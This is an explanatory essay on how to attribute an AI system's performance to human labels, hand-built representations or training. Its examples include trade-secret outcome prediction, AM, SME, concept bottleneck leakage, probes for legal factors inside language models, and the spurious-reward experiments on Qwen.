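With two parts there are only two orders. Let *L* stand for human labels and *R* for IBP as the reasoner. Where either is missing, its replacement (SMILE or Naive Bayes) does the job. If *v* is the accuracy of a combination, the two contributions are:

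- Labels: ½ [*v*(*L*) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(*L* and *R*) − *v*(*R*)]
- Reasoner: ½ [*v*(*R*) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(*L* and *R*) − *v*(*L*)]

Three of the four values are in the table: *v*(*L* and *R*) is 91.4, *v*(*L*) is 86.6 and *v*(*R*) is about 70. The fourth, *v*(neither), is the accuracy of Naive Bayes with SMILE's labels, and has to be assumed. If it is 65%, human labels contribute ½ × 21.6 + ½ × 21.4, or 21.5 points, and IBP contributes ½ × 5 + ½ × 4.8, or 4.9 points. Other assumptions give different shares:

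| Assumed accuracy of SMILE with Naive Bayes | Contribution of human labels | Contribution of IBP | Labels' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.0 points | 7.4 points | 76% |
| 65% | 21.5 points | 4.9 points | 81% |
| 70% | 19.0 points | 2.4 points | 89% |

The labels are 16.6 points ahead in every row because subtracting one formula from the other cancels the missing value and leaves only *v*(*L*) − *v*(*R*). Running the fourth combination would let us calculate the labels' share of the credit, but it couldn't change which part contributed more. The imprecision of "about 70%" matters more for the comparison. If the true figure were 74%, the labels' lead would shrink to 12.6 points.

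### Is it fair to say the labels did the work?

The results above depend on using Naive Bayes as the replacement for IBP. The same evaluation included a version of HYPO, which got 127 cases right and 9 wrong and abstained on the other 50. If abstentions count as failures, HYPO scored 68.3%, and replacing IBP with HYPO lowers the score by 23 points, slightly more than replacing the human labeller did. If the Shapley formulas use HYPO's score instead of that of Naive Bayes, the labels get 1.7 points *less* credit than the reasoner.

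But of the cases it answered, HYPO got 93.4% right, against 91.9% for IBP. Tossing a coin for each abstention would give it 81.7% overall. Bench-Capon considers the comparison a little unfair anyway, since HYPO wasn't designed to predict outcomes. I don't think any of these scores is the right one for every purpose, because a law student who wants good arguments can tolerate abstentions that would make a program useless to someone who has to decide every case. Abstentions also affect how to read SMILE's figure of about 70%, which could mean many wrong predictions or many missing ones, because a missing factor can make IBP abstain.

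An expert also has to supply part of IBP itself, including its issues, the link between each factor and an issue, and the default winners. Naive Bayes learns its weights from the outcomes, so the people who wrote the legal model could deserve credit for the 4.8-point difference between the two programs.

Changes to such a model can have large effects. ANGELIC is a later method for writing down a field's case law as a structured model. Researchers used 32 cases to test several trade secret programs built with it. The versions called "CATO", "Secrets" and "Refined" got 25, 29 and 31 right. But if people refined the model after seeing which cases it got wrong, the score of 31 is weak evidence of how it would do on new cases.

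Bench-Capon describes a small change of this kind in his own example. In Bribed, the only factor bearing on the information's value was that it could be reverse-engineered, so the plaintiff would have lost that issue and therefore the whole claim. He therefore let security measures count as evidence of value too, which he thought matched the court's reasoning in Mason's case. The labels stayed the same, but the plaintiff now had an argument on value and a precedent to support it.

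The human labels may have had an advantage unrelated to legal skill. A published opinion gives the court's reasons for its decision, so an analyst who reads it can learn who won before assigning the factors. If the security measures are borderline, knowing that the plaintiff won might lead the analyst to count them. The factor would then carry some information about the outcome, which is leakage. SMILE read summaries without any phrases about the outcome. There is no evidence that leakage inflated the score from the human labels, but comparing the two scores can't rule it out. To rule it out, analysts would have to label the same summaries that SMILE read, without knowing who won.

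SMILE's summaries could also omit facts that were in the analysts' texts, and SMILE had no way to find those. On the other hand, someone had already cut twenty pages down to what mattered, which is part of an analyst's job. The 21 points therefore reflect both SMILE's worse reading and the difference in text, which could have made the number larger or smaller.

The choice of factors is harder still to test, because every combination in the table uses the same 26 factors. Predicting each case from the others keeps that case's outcome out of the precedents, but it doesn't remove whatever the designers learned from the case when they drew up the list. CATO's factors came with 148 cases, and researchers analysed the remaining cases later for IBP. Scoring the later cases separately would be a fairer test of whether the factors work on lawsuits their designers hadn't studied.

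Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of factors mattered a great deal. Bench-Capon explains that HYPO's designers had too few cases for statistics, since even 13 dimensions would require hundreds or thousands of cases. Yet Naive Bayes did well with 186 cases once people had reduced each to a short list of factors, while word-based methods failed to learn most factors from a collection of similar size. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the analysts had turned a problem too big for the available data into one that a simple method could mostly solve.

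IBP and Naive Bayes still had to generalise rather than look up the answer. Thirteen factors on each side allow 8,192 combinations per side and about 67 million pairings, and the 186 precedents directly settle few of them.

So the claim that the system's success came from its human labels holds in a limited sense. People assigned factors much better than SMILE did, and this difference affected the results more than switching the reasoner to Naive Bayes. But SMILE had learned from 50 to 100 hand-marked sentences per factor. Its failure shows how well a learner of that period could do with that much text, and a better one might recover most of the 21 points. SMILE also depended on human labels, since people had marked its training sentences, so the experiment replaced only the human reading of each new case.

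### Language models and the same factors

Language models are the obvious replacement for SMILE because they handle negation and paraphrase far better. They can also replace the reasoner. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026), which Ashley co-authored, tested them in that role. The models received CATO's factors and hierarchy ready-made and had to work out which differences between two cases were legally significant.

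The cases were artificial. A generator picked four factors for each of two cases, and a program applied formal rules to produce the answer key. There were 253 such pairs for each of three tasks:

1. List the differences that could count against using the precedent.
2. For one given difference, decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
3. List all the significant differences, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent can't downplay.

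The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were accurate on the first task. They scored 65% to 92% on the second and only 11% to 34% on the third. They also used more reasoning on the answers they got wrong than on the ones they got right.

In this experiment the factors were perfect by construction, so all the errors came from the reasoning. A short program that follows the rules scores 100% on the third task, and replacing it with a language model lowers the score by at least 66 points. This is far more than the 4.8 points between IBP and Naive Bayes, but the two numbers measure different things. The program's output was the answer key, so it had to score 100%. The scoring was also strict, and a model that missed even one significant difference got no credit. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. One that could write and run code might reproduce the program.

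Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models to assign factors to real opinions or to predict who won, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 21-point gap language models have closed. Researchers have measured outcome prediction again since IBP, but with the factors already assigned. Examples include the ANGELIC programs and the system in Grabmair's *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (2016), which weighs the values behind trade secret law and learns the weights from past cases. Grabmair found its predictions promising compared with those of standard learning methods, but considered the case base too small for a rigorous statistical assessment.

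Updating the original comparison would mean giving a language model the same summaries SMILE used, having it assign the 26 factors, and running IBP and Naive Bayes on the result. This would also fill the empty cell with a current labeller. One obstacle is that most of the original case analyses are, according to Bench-Capon, unavailable to other researchers, which is why the later programs used only a subset.

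An evaluation should score the predictions as well as the labels. If a model labels each factor correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 right in only about 59% of cases. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a single one can reverse the prediction, as Mason's case shows.

A language model may also have learned the outcomes of these lawsuits in pretraining. It could then choose factors that fit the outcome, as an analyst might after reading the whole opinion. Removing the names would help a little, though a dispute over Lynchburg Lemonade is easy to recognise without them. Lawsuits decided after the model's training data ends would be a better test, if someone labelled them by hand for comparison.

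## Testing whether a label means the same to the system as to its readers

In the trade secret programs, a factor's name matters only to people. Replacing "Unique-Product" with "G15" throughout IBP would not change any prediction. The analyst uses the name to decide whether a lawsuit has the factor, and the reader uses it to follow the argument, but the program only compares strings of characters. An explanation built from such labels can make the program seem to understand far more than it does.

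In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint. McDermott thought these "wishful mnemonics" misled the programmer most of all. He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. Mitchell points out that researchers also name test sets after the skill they hope to measure, which leads to headlines claiming that computers read better than people, based on a score on one set of questions.

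### Renaming the parts

*Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, retells one of McDermott's examples, a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the link "looks much more dubious". The essay then suggests renaming everything, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody who saw only that could tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

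A practical test is to give the renamed program, with all its rules and data, to someone who has never seen it and ask what the symbols stand for. A single link between symbols is not enough to identify them. A lawyer who received a renamed IBP might recognise the shape of a trade secret claim and could see which factors favour the plaintiff, but would struggle to tell "Unique-Product" from another factor on the same issue. The two factors are distinguished by facts about products, which the analysts knew but did not put into the program.

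Renaming can also change a language model's behaviour, because the model learned the ordinary meanings of the words in pretraining. Suppose a prompt lists 26 factors by name and definition, and the model assigns them to cases. An investigator can replace the names with codes and keep the definitions. If accuracy drops, the model had been relying partly on its associations with the names. A harsher test swaps two names, so that "Deception" appears above the definition of security measures. If the model still assigns "Deception" to cases of deception, it is following the name and ignoring the definition. This matters a good deal if the people who wrote the definition meant something narrower than the everyday word.

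### Who made AM's numbers into numbers?

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat presented in 1976, is a harder case than the happiness node. It started with elementary ideas about sets and lists and built new concepts using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try and what looked interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

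Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how AM got from lists to numbers. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM generalised it into a test for whether they have the same length. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Removing the condition that the first items match is enough to turn this into a test of equal length.

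A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. The lists (apple, pear, plum) and (red, green, blue) both become (T, T, T). The program's term for the result was "BAGS-OF-Ts", which Lenat renamed "Numbers".

In Haase's view, Lenat thereby supplied part of the meaning, because AM produced only particular tokens and Lenat connected each one with the class of all lists of that length. I think the name contributed less than this suggests. Someone who saw only renamed symbols could still work out that joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) behaves like adding 2 and 3, because joining lists of Ts follows the same laws as adding whole numbers. The happiness node has no comparable structure from which someone could work out what it represents.

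The name CANONIZE was more misleading. It suggests a general ability to form abstractions, but the mechanism, which AM used once, recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists and couldn't work on its own output.

There was also a dispute about why AM had worked at all. Lenat first credited the heuristics, but in *EURISKO* (1983) he gave a different explanation. AM formed concepts by modifying pieces of code in the programming language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. When he applied the same kinds of change to the code for heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless. For AM's successor, EURISKO, he therefore designed a language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots, and small changes usually made sense again.

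For this reason, Lenat and Brown asked in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. If they were right about the importance of representation, part of AM's success is due to the people who designed LISP, and part of EURISKO's is due to Lenat's work on its language.

But heuristics differ from mathematics in many ways besides their fit with LISP, so the contrast between the two domains is weak evidence. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) counted three published explanations and objected that nobody had tested any of them rigorously. The third was that AM eventually stalled because it lacked common knowledge about the world.

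Dietterich was testing a fourth possibility. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that neither the heuristics nor LISP mattered much. A student, Weimin Shen, had already written a set of operators that found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without altering the code of the starting concepts. This is decent evidence that AM's way of editing LISP wasn't necessary for those concepts. It is weaker evidence of how much people contributed, because Shen chose his operators when AM's results were already well known. To settle the matter, someone would have to replace only AM's heuristics and, separately, only its representation.

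### Analogies between hand-built descriptions

Lenat's critics asked what a program's output meant. In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised the same problem about the input. They objected to programs, mainly the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), that find analogies between descriptions people have already prepared.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate how the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) works with two sentences, "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". The program first matches the relation "chased" in both sentences. It then matches the items that fill the same role, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy, and Fluffy to Squeaky. Each item can match only one item in the other sentence. When several mappings are possible, SME selects the one that preserves the largest connected system of relations.

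SME's results depend heavily on how the descriptions are worded. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues themselves give an example in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions use the relations *louder* and *bigger*. It can match them if the descriptions say that Fred's loudness is *greater* than Gina's and Bruno's size is *greater* than Peewee's. Both versions contain the same facts, but in the second a person has already expressed what the two situations have in common.

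Chalmers, French and Hofstadter suspected that this happened routinely. Harkness's digest of their paper, *Salient Sentence Summary*, includes their charge that the descriptions in SME's published examples were designed in just the right way for the analogy to come out. They also complained that BACON, a model of scientific discovery, received its data in a neat form that Kepler never had. They thought that forming the description is most of the work, and that no program can leave it to a separate module.

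In a strong 1998 reply, Forbus and colleagues say that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading partial matches, and that in several projects other programs computed many of the descriptions. Their best example is Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learned physical theories.

Phineas was given a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat to explain the changes. It searched its store of explained examples, found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to match the two behaviours. It then proposed a new process in which temperature takes the place of pressure. It filled in missing details, such as what counts as a path for the flow, from background knowledge and further analogies. Finally, it ran a simulation to check whether the new theory could explain the original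 observations.

Forbus and colleagues call the new process "heat-flow" for simplicity, but its name in the program was PROCESS-1, the kind of plain name McDermott wanted. If the process counts as a theory of heat flow, that is because of how the simulation uses it.

They also made the charge of hand-coding against Copycat, the program their critics offered as a better model. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *aabbcc* become?" It can treat different concepts, such as *successor* and *predecessor*, as similar only if its designers have linked them in advance. The designers also set the numbers that determine how readily the program uses each link. Given suitable descriptions of the alphabet and the planets, SME could work out that *abc* is to *abd* as Mercury, Venus, Earth is to Mercury, Venus, Mars. Somebody would have to tell Copycat beforehand that order in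 the alphabet can correspond to distance from the sun.

They count 88 relations in Phineas's heat example and 15 in a standard Copycat puzzle. This answers the claim that SME works only on tiny descriptions, though people can tailor a large description as easily as a small one.

They make two concessions that matter for attribution. They accept that, for some examples, Hofstadter is right to complain that SME has labels such as "heat" and "water" without any knowledge of the concepts. They also deny ever having said that SME discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system. SME received both descriptions and matched them, whereas discovery would also require retrieving one from memory. Whoever chose the pair therefore gets the credit for thinking of the solar system.

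Renaming symbols helps show what people still contribute to a match. If an investigator renames every symbol consistently across both descriptions, SME finds the same match. But the match normally disappears if the investigator renames the relations *separately* in each description, so that *greater* becomes G1 in one and G2 in the other. Whoever used the same word in both descriptions supplied the information that both situations involve the same relation. Phineas still depends partly on this kind of human contribution, because people devised the physics vocabulary that its examples share. But they didn't need to have the brick in mind when they devised it, so Phineas's success is much better evidence than an analogy between two descriptions written to be compared. A clean test would have different people describe the two situations without knowing that anyone planned to compare them.

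### When a concept score carries something else

SMILE and IBP together assigned named factors to a case, then predicted the winner from those factors alone. A concept bottleneck model has the same two steps, but a neural network learns both. The first step scores the input on concepts that people have named, and the second computes the answer only from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced the term, with knee X-rays and bird photographs as its main examples. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for "bone spurs" can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes.

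That correction makes sense only if the score means what its name says, and leakage can change what the score means. In an invented example, the plaintiffs in 100 lawsuits all took security measures. In 50 of the cases the defendant also used deception, and the plaintiff won exactly those 50. The model has a single concept, "security measures". Training adjusts both the concept score and the final step to reduce errors in the predicted winner.

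The model learns to give security measures a score of 0.62 in the cases with deception and 0.58 in the others. Any score above 0.5 counts as "present", so a reader sees the same correct label on all 100 cases. But the final step has learned to predict a win for the plaintiff whenever the score is above 0.60, and it gets every case right. It uses the 0.04 difference to detect deception, for which the model has no concept.

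| What the investigator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leaves the scores alone | 100 of 100 predictions are right |
| Replaces each score with the correct human label, 1 | The model predicts that every plaintiff wins, and 50 are right |
| Removes the deception from a case and keeps the security measures | The score falls from 0.62 to 0.58, although the named concept hasn't changed |

The second row is a swap test in which correct human labels surprisingly make the system perform worse. Any such drop is a useful warning sign. The third row is more specific because it identifies the fact that leaked.

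A difference between 0.62 and 0.58 could reflect better security measures in the first group, or a clearer description of them, rather than leakage. HYPO had good reason to grade such measures on an eight-point scale. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this legitimate information along with the leak, so the drop in accuracy can overstate the leakage. To separate the two, experts could grade the measures in each case without knowing who won. If the score still predicts the winner among cases with the same grade, it carries information about something other than the strength of the measures.

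Rounding can also miss leakage when the model has many concepts. The model might learn to mark "unique product" as present whenever there was deception, and the final step could learn to treat that false label as a sign of deception. This leak does show up as a labelling error that a person can find. In the single-concept example, the obvious fix is to add deception to the list of concepts, since leaking the information helped the model only because the list was incomplete.

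Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that real models of this kind encode information beyond their named concepts, and that natural remedies don't fully work. Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures of this leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). One captures the extra information that concept scores carry about the final answer, and the other captures the extra information that one concept's score carries about other concepts. Both strongly predicted how the models behaved when people intervened on the concepts. They are therefore useful for screening, though an investigator who sees a high value still has to work out what is leaking.

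### Looking for legal factors inside language models

An ordinary language model has no layer of named concepts to inspect. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors in the activations of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads.

Real opinions mix many factors, so a language model wrote short passages that each expressed one. A second model labelled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. People then checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels and agreed on 217.

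The first tool was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Zhang and Ashley trained a separate probe for each factor on about half the passages and tested it on the rest.

They scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Suppose two passages with the factor score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1. The passage with the factor scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For every factor in every model, the best probe's AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000.

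A probe of this kind draws on all the activations in a layer. To see whether a few components would be enough, Zhang and Ashley used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any one word. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features at each layer. They picked the feature that best separated the training passages for a factor and tested a classifier that used only that feature.

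| What the classifier sees, at the middle layer tested | Average AUC across the 26 factors, by model |
|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| The best single feature | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| The best five features | About 0.99 |

Single features reached 0.86 to 1.00 with the best of three layers for each factor. Choosing the layer on the test passages inflates these figures slightly, but the next-best layer typically scored only about 0.01 lower.

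These numbers are high, but naming each feature after its factor would be premature. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single indicator both that information *could* be reverse-engineered and that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it. A lawyer needs to keep these apart. The feature's AUC of 0.951 for the second factor doesn't show that it distinguishes them, because passages about the first factor make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples. A feature that couldn't tell the two factors apart at all could still score up to about 0.98. The full probes have too little error to be confusing the two factors, so the distinction is present in the activations even though this feature may not capture it.

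AUC can also hide many false alarms. For each factor, the test set has about 135 passages with it and roughly 3,800 without it. A classifier with an AUC near 0.95 might catch 85% of the passages with the factor and wrongly flag 10% of those without it, which would give about 115 correct flags and 380 wrong ones. Zhang and Ashley recommend also reporting results at fixed thresholds.

The most important limit comes from the experiment's own control. Another classifier, trained only on the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, also did almost perfectly, so the wording was enough to identify the factors without any language model. This was probably easier in the generated text than it would be in real opinions. Two of the four examples printed for the absence of security measures say that the company kept its specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls", even though they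 describe different companies and different kinds of information. A probe could succeed by picking up traces of familiar phrases, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did that or found a representation of the legal idea.

Better passages would use the same words to describe different facts. For example, "Acme sued Bolt. Acme had kept the formula in a safe" describes security measures taken by the plaintiff, while "Bolt sued Acme. Acme had kept the formula in a safe" describes measures taken by the defendant. If the company names vary at random from passage to passage, a classifier based on words and word pairs has no pattern to learn that would carry over to new passages, and its AUC should fall to about 0.5. A probe that still did well would be responding to who did what.

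Even then, the result would show only that the information is available inside the model, because later layers may not use it. The three models had no legal task in this experiment, and Zhang and Ashley left for future work the test of whether suppressing or amplifying the features changes a model's answers. It is therefore still unknown whether any of the three would use these features to compare cases or predict a winner.

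### The order of checks

An investigator can run four checks, starting with the easiest, to find out whether a system's "security measures" label means what lawyers mean by it. With a language model, the first three require access only to its inputs and outputs. Renaming the parts of a symbolic program also requires access to its rules and data.

1. **Rename.** Replace the label with a code and keep its definition. In a symbolic program, see whether an outsider can work out what the code stands for. In a language model, see whether the answers change.
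2. **Reword.** Describe the same facts in different language, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the original examples. The label should stay the same.
3. **Control for surface words.** Train a simple classifier on words and word pairs alone. If it matches the system, build pairs like the two Acme passages, in which the words stay and the facts change, and test again.
4. **Intervene.** In a concept bottleneck, set the concept by hand and see whether the answer changes as the concept's meaning says it should. In a language model, suppress the features that seem to represent security measures while the model does a task that depends on them. Then suppress random features of similar strength for comparison, and check that answers about unrelated factors stay the same.

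The last check can give a false negative if several features carry the same information, just as one of two overlapping layers looked dispensable in Lenz's ablation. This could happen with legal factors. When Zhang and Ashley repeatedly resampled the training passages for Qwen3-8B, the best five features for four of the factors kept changing but always came from a pool of eight or nine. For those factors, an investigator should suppress the whole pool before concluding that the model doesn't use the factor.

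## Testing whether training taught a skill or brought out an existing one

A model that improves after training on human labels may have learned the skill from them, or it may have had the skill already and only come to use it more often. To find out, an investigator can run a negative control, repeating the training with labels that carry no information, such as answers marked right or wrong by coin toss, while keeping the questions, the number of steps and the test the same. If the score still rises, the content of the labels can't have caused all of the original gain.

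### Random labels in a prompt

An early version of this control involved no training. A language model can often do a new task after reading a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones, and performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the format mattered more. The people who labelled the original examples had therefore contributed much more through the list of categories than through their judgements about individual examples.

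Flipped labels are a harsher test because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining rather than just adding noise. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes prompts in which every label was inverted while the answer key stayed correct, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. The largest models fell below chance, but GPT-3 models fell only to chance, which means they stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings but didn't learn the new ones. Min's result therefore doesn't hold for every model and every kind of wrong label.

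Later training also matters. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow flipped labels, and further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Small models still had trouble in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where about 52% of predictions on two sentiment tests matched the flipped labels, roughly what guessing would give. (The paper also stresses that no prediction matched both the true and the flipped label, but with only two labels none could.)

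A signal meant to be uninformative can be right by accident. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model answers a question, reads a message about whether it was right, and tries again. Spurious messages worked better than no messages, though not as well as real ones. The paper's explanation is that on hard questions the first answer is usually wrong, so a message marking it wrong is often correct.

### Random rewards in training

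In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

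| Reward | When an answer earns it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

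Rewarding Qwen by coin toss produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. But random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and made some of them worse. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition, random rewards still raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than Qwen's training data, every type of reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

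Shao and colleagues found that training had strengthened one of the model's existing habits. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

A simpler intervention strengthens the case for elicitation. Forcing the untrained model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. One sentence can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had the skill. But increased use of code explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, the increase in code use would have raised the score by about 10 points, less than half of that gain.

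### Does the update rule favour old habits?

Shao and colleagues suspected that the training method, GRPO, was the cause. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens (pieces of text) in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. When coin tosses set the rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so these changes should cancel out.

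They may not cancel exactly, because GRPO clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the round, clipping removes pushes that would move it further away and keeps those that would bring it back. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so the limit never affects it. Clipping therefore tends to favour whatever the model already does often. This helps a model with a good habit, like Qwen's use of code, but not a model without one.

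In their experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain with clipping turned off, although some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and largely the same settings but found that scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

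The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because the ordinary part is large but averages zero under random rewards, and a much smaller push that always goes in the same direction could still add up. The conflicting experiments are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation, but results vary so much between runs that a handful on each side can't settle the question.

### Had the model seen the test?

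Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorised the test questions. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

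They then generated new arithmetic problems, with five or ten steps each, that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, which surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

This is good evidence that MATH-500 was a poor test for Qwen. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the whole effect, because the new problems are also of a different kind. A long calculation with awkward fractions gives a model less chance to switch to a better method than a competition problem does. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling stored answers can't explain. But when they retold a problem with a different story, Qwen stopped using code.

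Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined Qwen's internals after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the model had become more confident of the answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, where they could raise or lower the score on contaminated questions by amplifying or damping certain components. On LiveMathBench the gains were small, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute those gains to better formatting and existing ability. The same training run may therefore bring out memorised answers on one test and an existing skill on another.

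### Do strong models tolerate bad rewards better?

Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how often the model is already right. If *c* of 16 answers are correct, random rewards give the correct answers an expected *c*(16 − *c*)/16 fewer units of credit than they should have received. This loss is 4 units with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14, so bad rewards do less damage when the model is nearly always right.

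The formula also gives 1.75 for a model with only 2 correct answers, so it can't by itself explain why strong models do better than weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that for strong models, more of the loss comes from unrewarded right answers and less from rewarded wrong ones. In their experiments, a strong Llama model that had been trained on another model's outputs improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues describe both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

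Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this explanation more directly. They took two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. Each checkpoint answered a set of generated arithmetic problems, and coin tosses set the rewards. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, with identical rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

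| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards. Wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints received the same number of them. Memorised answers can't explain it either, because the problems were new, though mid-training may have included problems of a similar form. The experiment is less informative about clipping, which could affect the two checkpoints differently because they assign different probabilities to the same words.

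Mao and colleagues also prove that independent coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key with any other would not change the possible training runs or their probabilities. The proof applies only if nobody uses the key to choose among the runs. Picking out the run that reached 80% uses the key, so the average gain is the fairer measure.

### What a negative control doesn't show

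When random rewards raise a model's score, training may have brought out a way of reasoning, a memorised answer, or just the format that the test expects, and the gain alone doesn't show which. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question, sharply lowered Qwen's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it got without the template. Before crediting training with a gain, an investigator should therefore test the untrained model with several prompts and use its best score as the baseline.

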